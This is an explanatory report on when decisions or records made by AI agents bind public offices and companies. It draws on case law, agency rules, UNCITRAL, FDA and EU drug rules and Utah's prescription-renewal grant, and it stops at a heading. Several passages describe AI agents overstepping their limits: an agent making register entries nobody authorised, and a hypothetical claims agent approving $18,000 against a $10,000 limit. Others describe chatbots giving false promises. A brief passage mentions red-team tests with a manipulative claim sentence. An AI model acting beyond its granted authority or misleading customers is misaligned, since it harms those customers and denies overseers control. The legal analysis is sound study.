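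In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant that the payment would settle Pintarich's whole debt. But two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano, the tax officer, had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay, and wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much interest. Since nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, nobody had decided to cancel it, despite the letter's wording. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

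Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether Celantano's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest and was doing his job. If he had dictated a letter, then signed and sent a mistyped version without checking it, the office could not have disowned the result. Kerr saw no reason to treat a template differently. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, because government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and he wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

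The two approaches have different consequences for the licensing office. When the agent changes "pending" to "refused", there is an outward act, but no person has considered the application, so on the majority's approach it is still undecided. That helps a builder whose entry is marked "refused", but a builder whose entry is marked "renewed" has no renewal and may be working without a licence. The agent reads certificates and weighs complaints, which somewhat resembles deliberation. But the majority looked for a conclusion in the mind of the Deputy Commissioner or a delegate, and had no occasion to consider whether a machine's reasoning could take its place.

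Kerr's approach better protects people who rely on the register, since an entry there looks like a decision to everyone who reads it. It still may not make the agent's entries count as decisions, because he put great weight on Celantano's authority. By contrast, he imagined a dog catcher issuing a tax demand, which anyone may safely disregard. The IT administrator has no more right to license builders than the dog catcher has to collect tax, although a builder reading the register can't see who made the entry. If the registrar had personally connected the agent, Kerr's reasoning would give a much stronger basis for treating its entries as the registrar's decisions.

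*Pintarich* does not settle the matter for every statute. The majority described its two elements as a general account of decision-making that might not fit every issue. The court also refused to let Pintarich argue, for the first time on appeal, that the letter bound the office by contract or by estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. A builder who raised those arguments from the start might do better.

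### What happens to entries that nobody had the power to make

If no decision took place, as the majority held in *Pintarich*, the power remains unused and the registrar can still decide the application. Kerr also discussed a different category, purported decisions, which look like decisions but have a serious legal defect. Many of them continue to have practical effect until someone with a sufficient interest persuades a court to set them aside. Australian law also sometimes lets the decision-maker treat its own defective decision as a nullity and decide again. The tax office chose not to argue that Celantano's letter was a purported decision.

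A builder who thinks the agent's refusal is void would therefore be unwise to carry on working. In England, the builder would have to apply for judicial review promptly and in any event within three months. Sales thinks courts should be more willing to extend this period for automated decisions, because outsiders may need longer to find out how the system worked.

An agent could also deal with thousands of applications before somebody noticed that it lacked authority, whereas an unauthorised clerk might deal with a few dozen. Sales considers what a court should do when a ruling for one person implies that many earlier decisions were unlawful too. Judges have said that the law must prevail even if chaos follows, but he had difficulty finding a case in which a court granted a remedy while expecting chaos. In several cases, the likely harm to the public was an additional ground for refusing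 a remedy. He suggests that courts might do justice to the person who sued while giving the authority time to repair its system. Under such an order, other builders might keep licences of doubtful validity for months.

### The Quebec arbitrator

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (April 2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's decision because he had left too much of it to AI. Osman, a care provider, had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body for a period when it offered places but wasn't paid. Under their agreement, an arbitrator chosen from a list of ten decided such disputes. He dismissed the claim because notice of the dispute had come long after a 90-day deadline. He cited one article and four earlier decisions in support, but nobody could find the article and none of the decisions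 existed.

Quebec law allows a court to annul an arbitral award on only a few grounds, which do not include errors of law or the use of AI. Justice Sheehan relied on the ground that the arbitration had not followed the agreed procedure, because parties who choose an arbitrator can expect that arbitrator to decide. He added that writing out the reasons is part of deciding well, since people often find that their first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. Arbitrators must also keep deliberations secret, and public confidence in arbitration depends on arbitrators doing the work themselves. They may still use researchers, clerks and translation aids if they remain responsible for the writing.

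Because all the authorities cited in the reasoning were false, Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result. He needed neither expert evidence nor an account of how the arbitrator had used the software. An arbitrator who copied an AI's reasoning with genuine citations would have delegated just as much, but the parties might never have found out.

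Lawyers soon read the ruling as relevant beyond arbitration. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) treats it as guidance for judicial decisions, and Torkin Manes extends it to administrative tribunals. The judgment gives them some support. Sheehan cited a Supreme Court of Canada ruling that a body must exercise its statutory powers itself unless the law allows delegation, and the Canadian Judicial Council, which forbids judges to delegate decisions to a computer program.

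But he stated that other awards with false references or AI drafting need not be set aside. A court has to weigh how serious the failing was and whether it affected the result. He also left open how courts should treat such failings on judicial review, where a court might uphold a reasonable decision despite a procedural failing. An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement, so parties who had agreed to AI drafting would presumably have less to complain about. A registrar's authority comes from a statute, which the registrar and a builder cannot change by agreement.

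The immigration cases that the health body cited are closer to the situation of a public office. The Federal Court of Canada had rejected challenges to decisions by officers who used Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays applicants' information conveniently. Sheehan distinguished those cases because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made each decision. The licensing agent is at the other extreme because it enters "refused" by itself. Cases where an official approves an agent's proposal fall in between, depending on how much the official actually reviews the proposal.

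### Decisions "taken to be" an official's

A legislature can remove most of these doubts by passing a statute that expressly allows a computer to decide. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells Australian agencies that they need express legislative authority before a system itself makes an administrative decision under legislation. The provision must set out which decisions it covers and identify, by position or title, a person with ultimate responsibility. It usually says that a decision made by the system "is taken to be made by" that person, such as a minister or the agency's head. If the agency is a separate legal entity, the provision can name the entity instead.

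Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 similarly allows a computer to make benefits decisions that belong to the Secretary of State, provided that one of the Secretary of State's officers is responsible for the computer's operation.

With such a clause, the agent's refusal would legally be the registrar's, even if nobody had thought about the application. The lack of a mental process, which defeated Pintarich's case, would no longer matter. The builder would also know whose decision to challenge.

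One objection is that a clause of this kind makes an official responsible for a decision without ensuring that anyone exercises judgement. The legislature may have given the decision to a registrar because it wanted an experienced person to consider whether each builder was fit to work, and the clause treats the registrar as having done so even if nobody did. Sales's argument about fairness supports this objection, because he holds that people value being heard by another human being and that officials need to step in when the ordinary rule would produce an unfair result.

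Defenders of these clauses can reply that the Carltona principle is similar. The law attributes thousands of decisions to ministers who never saw the files, because citizens and Parliament need somebody to answer for those decisions. Since the legislature chose to require the registrar's judgement, it can also remove that requirement.

That reply is convincing for rule-bound decisions, which never needed much judgement, but weaker for discretionary ones. Under Carltona, a civil servant considers the case and the law treats that person's conclusion as the minister's, whereas under a clause about computers there may be no human conclusion to attribute. A legislature can still choose this, but it should realise that it is giving up individual human consideration, not just reassigning it to another official. It can restore some of that consideration by letting an official replace the computer's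 decision. Under the drafting guidance, which covers such powers, agencies should work out whether people can seek review of the replacement decision.

### Australia's bills and planned framework

In 2015, the Australian government introduced Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare. The scheme wrongly identified many debts and affected hundreds of thousands of people. In July 2023, a royal commission found it unlawful and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, which Australia still lacks.

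The government has sought wider powers to automate decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. It introduced a bill on 14 May 2026, according to the Justice and Equity Centre's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). As iTnews reports in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Forming a state of mind is close to the mental process that the judges could not find in *Pintarich*.

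Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would automate judgements about people's most basic rights and make those judgements harder to review. The Human Technology Institute (2026), which he co-directs, told a Senate committee that the bill needed additional safeguards. *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) summarises further amendments that were before the Senate on 18 August.

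In aged care, by contrast, Parliament moved to give human judgement more weight. In November 2025, the government required the use of a tool that classifies older people's eligibility for funding from information that human assessors collect. The assessors could not override the tool, even when it gave a lower classification to someone whose health had worsened. iTnews reported in July 2026 that the department had received 834 requests for internal review, and that the Senate had passed a bill to put the assessors' professional judgement first. The independent MP Kate Chaney later complained that the eventual fix covered only results that were "clearly incorrect".

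Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill on 7 September. As she describes it in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require human oversight and a power of override for high-risk decisions throughout the federal government. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would also prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. That would be close to the opposite of the NDIS bill.

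The House of Representatives was still considering Chaney's bill on 5 November, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), from the Vietnamese news service Tin Tức TTXVN. The Attorney-General's Department had finished a public consultation on the government's own framework in January 2025 but had not announced when it would publish a draft.

New disclosure rules will arrive sooner, on 10 December 2026. Federal agencies and many businesses will then have to state in their privacy policies when they use personal information in programs that make, or substantially contribute to, significant decisions about people. According to *When The Machine Decides* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, the privacy regulator interprets this so broadly that an employer can be covered merely by letting staff draft performance assessments with an AI chat tool, if those assessments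 determine promotions. A registrar in a federal agency who had only "heard that some automation is running" would therefore have good reason to find out more. Disclosing the agent to builders would not give it authority to decide.

### The United States

The nearest American doctrine concerns private organisations rather than software. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) that the federal government may give a private body governmental authority only if the body is subordinate to an agency that supervises it. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company calculates figures that the Federal Communications Commission uses to set charges on telephone carriers. Opponents complained that the commission merely rubber-stamped the company's work. The court replied that the arrangement was lawful because the company's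 recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the Federal Trade Commission has enough control over a private authority that polices horse racing and can impose penalties before the commission reviews them. The Fifth Circuit held that review at the end of the process left the private authority in charge. The Sixth Circuit found the commission's oversight sufficient, at least to defeat a challenge to the statute as a whole. In September 2026, both sides' requests for Supreme Court review were pending.

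An agent that drafts renewals for an official to approve resembles the telephone company, while one that writes straight to the register resembles the racing authority. The analogy is loose because software that an agency runs itself is not a private organisation. It fits better if an outside company operates the agent and controls how it decides. The 2025 ruling is also more tolerant of easy approval than the English cases on rubber-stamping, but it addresses the different question of whether the Constitution permits an arrangement that Congress has already authorised. Since the doctrine limits the federal government, a state registrar would have to look to that state's own law on delegation.

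## When does a record changed by an AI agent bind a company or other private body?

A registrar can delegate a power to decide only if the law allows it. A company, by contrast, can usually choose who approves refunds or settles claims, and can change that choice later, but its customers rarely know whom it has chosen. Courts therefore often have to decide whether an outsider can hold a company to something that no authorized person approved. They developed rules for this long before companies used software, in disputes over what employees, brokers and other representatives had done.

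### Four rules about representatives

Lawyers call such a representative an agent, in a sense unrelated to AI. A representative has actual authority if the company has granted it, in words or by implication. If an insurer's rules let a claims handler approve claims of up to $10,000, the handler's approval of a $7,000 claim binds the insurer.

Apparent authority depends on what the company has led an outsider to believe. If the same handler approves $15,000, a customer with no reason to suspect a limit can probably hold the insurer to it, because the insurer put the handler in charge of the claim. The handler's own assurances would not be enough to create apparent authority.

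A company can also ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards with knowledge of the important facts. A manager with a high enough limit who learns of the $15,000 approval and pays the claim anyway has ratified it. A representative may appoint a subagent if the company has agreed. For example, an insurer might let a firm of loss adjusters hire a local surveyor, who can then arrange inspections on the insurer's behalf.

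The Legal 500's *Who Can Bind Your Business* (2026) describes a recent English dispute about an employee, Robert O'Leary, who had signed an indemnity related to a building project in London. His company argued that he was not really a manager and could not bind it. The court found that the company had delegated authority to him, partly through a board resolution, and added that apparent authority would have been enough. The company damaged its case by not calling O'Leary as a witness, or the two managers who had supposedly delegated the authority. A company that disputes an AI agent's act cannot call the agent as a witness, so it would have to rely on whoever configured the agent and on logs, which may show only an administrator's name.

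### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent agrees to act for someone, owes that person loyalty and may have to pay for exceeding its authority. Software can do none of this because it has no legal personality, but the business that runs it does, and can be an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which an American court in 2024 allowed a claim that a vendor of AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent.

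Courts can still apply much of agency law to the organisation that deploys an AI agent. Apparent authority is the easiest part to apply, since it depends on how the organisation behaved towards the outsider. For actual authority, the law firm Baker McKenzie points to the permissions, credentials and instructions that a company gave the software. But if an IT administrator with no right to approve claims set the permissions, they are weak evidence of what the company wanted.

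Ratification traditionally requires a representative who acted, or claimed to act, for the company. A court could instead ask whether the company had accepted the administrator's act of connecting the agent, or had adopted the entry as its own. One AI agent cannot appoint another as a subagent. If it passes part of a task to another agent, the court would have to ask whether anyone in the company had agreed to this.

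DLA Piper's *The rise of agentic AI* notes that companies can defend themselves when human agents act outside the scope of their authority, but may be strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, for everything an AI agent does. This is a warning about unsettled law, not a summary of court decisions. Even with human agents, the defence is little help against an outsider who had good reason to trust the agent.

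A deployer also cannot easily avoid responsibility by arguing that its agent was unpredictable. According to Baker McKenzie, a California statute seems to reject the argument that an AI system's autonomy relieves those behind it of accountability. *Law at the Speed of AI* reaches a similar conclusion under negligence law. Published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, and a deployer needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen.

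### Laws that attribute automated acts to their user

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), drafted in 1999, addressed part of this problem before modern AI existed. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the act is in force in every American state except New York. In the Massachusetts version, the Legislature's *Section 14* provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed the agents' actions.

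Section 9 of the Act attributes a record to a person if it resulted from that person's act, including the operation of that person's software. The drafters gave the example of a computer that orders goods when stock runs low, and found the necessary intention in how people program and use the machine. They had in mind software that follows preset instructions, but foresaw programs that might learn from experience and expected courts to adapt. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's AI agents can probably enter binding transactions for their users under these rules.

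UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to carry out that action. The accompanying guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

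The guide applies these rules to an insurance claim that a system rejects automatically. According to the guide, the drafters avoided the word "decision" because it might imply that the software has a will of its own. Under the Model Law, an insurer's approval or rejection does not lose legal effect merely because no human reviewed it. The approach in *Pintarich* was very different, and the tax office's letter failed because no official had reached the conclusion it stated.

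After attributing an entry to someone, a court may still have to decide whether it binds the company. UNCITRAL treats attribution as a step that normally comes before liability, and leaves agency law in place. If a court attributed an entry to the administrator who connected the software, for example, it would still have to decide whether the administrator was acting for the company. UETA similarly leaves the effect of a record to other law. Both texts concern dealings between parties, so they offer little help with a purely internal act, such as a manufacturer's release of a batch of medicine.

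Businesses can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on the rules in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose with UNCITRAL in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not approved their May draft. Household customers are unlikely to negotiate such terms.

### Early cases

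*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

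The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It did not have to consider whether the chatbot had authority or had formed a contract, though news reports often present the decision as a ruling that a company must keep its chatbot's promises. Enforcing a promise would have produced much the same sum, because the damages were the difference between the full and reduced fares. In an email to a legal discussion group, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

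A Chinese court reached the opposite result around the turn of 2026. A man named Liang asked an AI application about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. According to Sixth Tone, the application then told him that it would compensate him if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued and lost, because the court held that the AI could not make legally binding statements of intent and that its developer had not authorised it to make them for the company. Song and Wang explain that the developer had also met its duty of care by using common methods to improve accuracy and warning users about errors. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed.

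The two rulings can be reconciled despite their different outcomes, since both concerned whether the company had taken reasonable care. Air Canada's chatbot gave customers information about the airline's own fares, whereas Liang used an information tool that came with warnings and made an odd promise. An insurer that displays "approved" in a customer's account looks much more like Air Canada.

A dispute in Toronto came closer to testing apparent authority but never reached court. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* describes how "Quinn from BMW Toronto" offered a customer 27,162.79 Canadian dollars for his car. The dealer then withdrew the offer, saying that Quinn was a chatbot and that the real figure was 20,000. A manager said Quinn was only meant to relay offers from human staff, which the customer had no way of knowing. The dealer honoured the higher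 offer after journalists called.

Courts are also considering agents that customers use on a company's systems. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon, according to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*. The court found that a user's permission did not override Amazon's prohibition. An appeals court vacated that order in August, according to The Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026), so the question remains unsettled.

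### An approval above the limit

Suppose a home insurer deploys an AI agent to handle claims, with written instructions to approve no more than $10,000. The claims system accepts any amount. After a storm, a customer claims $12,000 for a roof, which the policy covers, and $6,000 for a greenhouse, which it excludes. The agent marks the whole claim "approved", and the customer's online account shows $18,000. The customer orders a new greenhouse and pays a $2,000 deposit that the builder won't return. A week later, a supervisor notices the entry.

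The insurer owes the $12,000 for the roof whether or not the entry is binding, because its approval limit determines who may approve a claim, not what the policy covers. For the same reason, it would still owe the money if the agent had wrongly marked the claim "denied". Under Article 10 of the Model Law, a party also cannot excuse a breach by saying that it used an automated system.

The greenhouse case is harder. The customer can argue that the insurer chose to display the approval and never mentioned a limit, which is the usual basis for apparent authority. Even if the AI agent had apparent authority, a promise to pay something the policy excludes usually binds only if the customer gave something in return, for example by dropping a dispute over a larger sum. The customer could also argue estoppel, having relied on the approval, but many American courts refuse to use it to extend a policy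 to losses it excludes.

The customer's remaining claim is for misrepresentation. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* stresses that a statement can mislead a customer even if it changes no contract. This claim would recover the wasted deposit but not the price of the greenhouse. The insurer would reply that the customer should have read the exclusion. *Moffatt* only partly helps the customer, because it is more reasonable to expect people to know their own policy than to check one web page against another.

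| How a court treats the approval | Roof | Greenhouse | Customer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds nothing to the policy | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| It was a negligent misrepresentation | $12,000 | $2,000 | $14,000 |
| It binds the insurer in full | $12,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 |

The supervisor can reopen the claim, have someone with a high enough limit approve the roof, and tell the customer at once that the greenhouse is not covered. After that notice, the customer would find it hard to blame the insurer for any further spending on the greenhouse. The correction should be a new entry beside the old one, because the old one is evidence of what the customer saw.

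Arguing that the agent made a mistake probably won't help the insurer much either. Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries may leave out, stops a customer from relying on an automated action only if the insurer could not reasonably have expected the action and the customer knew or should have known that the insurer did not expect it. An insurer that lets its system accept any amount will struggle to meet the first condition. As for the second, $18,000 for a roof and a greenhouse would not alert most customers, though $18 million would. UETA's rule on errors doesn't help the insurer, because it protects individuals who make a mistake when dealing with a machine. The ordinary law of mistake governs errors by the company's own machine.

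If the supervisor notices the entry and stays silent, the insurer's position gets worse. The customer may pay the builder the remaining $4,000, which would raise the loss from the misleading entry to the full $6,000. Silence can also amount to ratification if the supervisor knew the facts and had authority to approve $18,000, so a supervisor with a $15,000 limit could not ratify the entry. Even a valid ratification would supply only the missing authority, and the customer would still need a reason why the approval of an excluded loss binds the insurer.

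If instead the log recorded the excess but nobody read it, ratification would be hard to establish because it depends on knowledge, though a court might well find the insurer careless. UNCITRAL considered a rule for working out what a company knows or intends when its software acts alone. One suggestion was to infer this from the system's design and the circumstances in which the company put it into operation, but UNCITRAL left the question to judges.

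### Managing AI agents like employees

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, proposed in 2026 that companies adapt the controls they already use for staff. A company would distinguish what an agent can access from what it has actual authority to do, and would back up written instructions with technical limits and approval gates. It would test agents that hold significant authority under realistic and hostile conditions, for instance to see whether they resist attempts to expand that authority. If an agent exceeded its authority, the company could narrow its permissions, retrain it, suspend it or stop using it.

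The hypothetical insurer might have prevented the dispute by having its claims system hold any approval above $10,000 until a person confirmed it, or by having testers submit a claim containing the sentence "your manager has already agreed to $18,000".

The proposal does not change when an outsider can hold the company to an entry. An insurer with excellent controls may still have to honour an approval that it displayed to a customer. However, the controls can help to show reasonable care, which was central to the Chinese developer's defence and missing from Air Canada's.

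GRC Report, a publication on corporate governance and risk, objects to comparing agents with employees. It says that listing an agent as an employee on an organisation chart only shows where managers hope responsibility will fall, and will confuse later investigations. It would treat agents as third-party software, with checks on the supplier and contract terms about liability. That is a fair criticism of the label, since software cannot answer for its conduct as a dismissed employee might. But a technical limit would have stopped the $18,000 approval, and a supplier's contract would not. The general counsel in the discussion reported by The Legal 500 would give each agent a named human owner and delegate to it as rigorously as they delegate the right to sign contracts. This keeps the useful controls and makes clear who is responsible.

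### Giving authority through legal instruments

*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further by proposing an Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Organisations would register each AI system as a "legal object" tied to an identified person or company. They would approve and delegate through executed legal instruments that pair legal terms with code. Software would test each of the agent's actions against those terms as it happened. The instruments could also reflect the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment.

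The insurer's claims director would then sign an instrument that lets the agent approve claims up to $10,000. The $18,000 approval would fail the test, and nobody could raise the limit by clicking "approve" in a chat window. In a later dispute, the insurer could produce the document behind each entry. That would have helped in O'Leary's case, where the company could not adequately explain how its delegation had worked.

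The paper presents the architecture as a response to a "legal attribution gap" that existing legal infrastructure cannot manage. That overstates the gap for a case like the insurer's, because UETA and ordinary negligence law can already connect the entry to the insurer. The paper also cites *Moffatt* as an example of a deployer's responsibility. Its argument is stronger for chains of agents that cross several companies, where a court might have a suitable rule but no practical way to find out which company's agent did what.

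Instruments of this kind cannot remove a customer's rights under the general law. The paper lists remaining common-law liability and participants outside the framework among its limits, and empirical validation among its open questions. A public registry might weaken claims of apparent authority by letting outsiders look up an agent's limits. It seems reasonable to expect a bank accepting a large indemnity to check the registry, but not a homeowner who has just read "approved" on an insurer's website. If the IT administrator signed the instrument instead of the claims director, it would not give the agent actual authority, however well the software enforced its limits.

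## What do rules for medicines, health care and finance require of whoever changes a record?

The law on representatives mostly applies after an entry has misled somebody. Some industries also have rules that apply beforehand, because a wrong entry there can harm a patient or empty a bank account. Those rules set out who may make a change, how the system must identify that person and what the log must contain. They were written mostly with human staff in mind, so one often has to infer whether software can fill the role.

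### Releasing a batch of medicine in the United States

When a factory produces a batch of blood-pressure tablets, American manufacturing rules give the company's quality control unit the authority to approve or reject the batch after a review of the production and test records. If the company keeps those records electronically, it must also follow Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1997.

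Part 11 requires authority checks to ensure that only authorized individuals can sign a record, alter it or perform the operation at hand. An ordinary access check might establish only that a technician has a valid login, while an authority check must also stop a technician authorized only to enter test results from releasing the batch. In effect, the company has to match permission to authority, a requirement the invented licensing office would fail.

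The system must also keep a secure audit trail, with a computer-generated timestamp for each entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. A correction must not hide the earlier value. If a technician changes a tablet's measured strength from 89% to 98% of the labelled dose, an inspector must be able to see both figures. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself.

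Part 11 is strictest about signatures. Each electronic signature must belong to one person, and nobody else may reuse it. The company must verify that person's identity before issuing it. Unless the signature relies on biometrics, it needs at least two components, such as a user ID and a password. The signed record must show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Only the owner may use the signature, and the company must ensure that anyone else would need an accomplice to use it.

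A quality manager who gives an agent her user ID and password therefore defeats the purpose of these rules, even if the agent never makes a mistake. The company could instead give the agent its own login. The audit trail would then show that software had made an entry, just as laboratory instruments have long written their readings directly into such systems. But the agent's login would not be an electronic signature, because Part 11 defines an electronic signature as the equivalent of an individual's handwritten one. An agent can assemble the batch file and enter results, but a person must still complete any step that requires a signature.

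The manufacturing rules let a machine replace a person for some tasks. Traditionally, one worker weighed an ingredient and a second worker checked the weight. Since 2008, the rules have let automated equipment do the weighing if one person checks that it worked properly. The FDA has accepted software for a measurable task with a clear right answer, but that does not imply it would accept software for the decision to release a batch.

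In 2003, the FDA announced that it would interpret Part 11 narrowly and would not normally enforce its specific requirements on validation and audit trails, although the underlying manufacturing rules still apply. It made no such exception for authority checks or signatures, the two parts that matter most for agents.

### Europe's current rules and its draft on AI

In the European Union, a manufacturer may not put a batch of medicine on the market until a Qualified Person has certified it. A Qualified Person is a named individual with the training and experience that EU law prescribes. Annex 11, the part of the EU's manufacturing guidelines on computerised systems, requires batch-release software to let only Qualified Persons certify batches, and to use an electronic signature to record who certified each one. The system should also record who entered, changed, confirmed or deleted data,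 and when. Companies should document the reason for a change as well, which Part 11 does not require.

That version of Annex 11 dates from 2011 and is still in force in late 2026. In 2025, the European Commission consulted on a revised text and a new Annex 22 on AI. The revised Annex 11 would require every user to have a personal account and would restrict shared accounts to read-only access, so several agents could no longer write through one service account.

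Annex 22 has not taken effect. IntuitionLabs (2026), a technology company that serves drug manufacturers, reported in August that no final text had replaced the draft. GMP Publishing reported that, according to a European Medicines Agency official, inspectors had finished reviewing the comments on the draft. According to Scilife, a software vendor, the agency aimed to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission would then have to adopt the text and set the date it takes effect. The annexes are guidance on how to meet obligations under EU legislation, but a manufacturer that ignores them can expect problems at its next inspection.

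According to cgmptrend's *Annex 22* (2025), the draft annex covers only static, deterministic models, which do not change while in use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In less critical work, a qualified person must take responsibility for making sure the output is suitable. For the models it allows, the draft requires a clear statement of intended use, performance measures, well-managed test data and continuing oversight, according to *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*.

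Under this draft, an agent built on a language model could not release the tablets, but it could probably draft a training schedule for the factory's staff. Summarizing the batch record for the Qualified Person is harder to classify. The manufacturer could call this task non-critical because a person makes the decision. But if the agent leaves out a failed test, the Qualified Person may certify a batch they would otherwise have rejected, so the summary could easily affect product quality.

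The draft would exclude a language model from critical uses even if the manufacturer froze it and fixed its settings, which makes the output much more repeatable. This is cautious, but a language model's error rate can be hard to measure. A company can test a model that sorts tablets into "cracked" and "intact" by counting its errors on a few thousand photographs. This is much harder to do for a model that reads a 200-page batch file and explains in prose why the batch should go on sale.

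### Prescriptions and standing orders

A prescription authorizes a pharmacist to dispense a medicine to a patient. In the United States, state law determines who may write one. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) lists the usual prescribers as doctors, some nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A prescriber's licence identifies them, and the pharmacist can check it. The prescriber normally also keeps a medical record of what they found and why they prescribed.

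However, health care has long had a way to authorize acts in advance. A physician can sign a standing order, which lets other staff treat any patient who meets stated criteria. A clinic's order for flu vaccination might let nurses vaccinate every adult who has not had that season's vaccine, specify the dose, exclude anyone who has had a severe allergic reaction to it, and explain when to call a doctor. The nurses can then vaccinate hundreds of people the physician never meets. In many states, a health official has signed a similar order that lets pharmacists dispense naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, to people without an individual prescription.

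Hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, may use a standing order only if the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy have approved it and it follows recognised guidelines. The hospital must review each order regularly, and a practitioner responsible for the patient must date and sign the order in that patient's record.

A standing order resembles the authorization that the registrar in the licensing office never signed. In it, someone with authority over the decision specifies the act, the people it covers and the exceptions before anyone acts. A physician cannot necessarily sign one for an AI agent, however. The nurse who applies the order has her own licence, which she can lose if she vaccinates someone with an obvious allergy. She can also notice things the order does not mention, such as a patient who seems confused about where he is.

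### Utah's grant to an AI system

Utah has tried to authorize software openly. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company to set aside particular state rules for a limited time if the agency in charge of those rules also signs. The first such agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for patients who request it online. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is still headed "draft", but the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The service opened in January 2026.

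| Element | What the agreement specifies |
|---|---|
| Who may act | Doctronic, using its AI system |
| Action | Authorize a pharmacist to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Patients | Utah residents, after checks on their identity and prescription |
| Medicines | A list of 192, with no controlled substances |
| Outside the grant | New prescriptions and changes to treatment |
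| Log | Every decision point, available for review |
| Reports | Monthly, including renewals accepted and denied and how often physicians agreed |
| End | After 12 months, or earlier if the office or Doctronic chooses, for any reason |

A patient proves who they are through an outside identity service and photographs the label on their medicine. The system checks that the names match and searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories, for any more recent prescription. If it finds a different dose, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and allergies, and whether they have had the necessary blood tests. If the system approves the renewal, it sends the prescription to the pharmacy labeled as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

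Human review decreases in stages. In the original plan, a physician would check the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached a pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. From then on, physicians would check 5 to 10% each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a later, stricter version, in which each group of medicines separately needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval to move to the next stage. The state also removed butalbital (an ingredient in headache pills) and flecainide (a treatment for irregular heartbeats) from the list.

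### Who renews the prescription in Utah?

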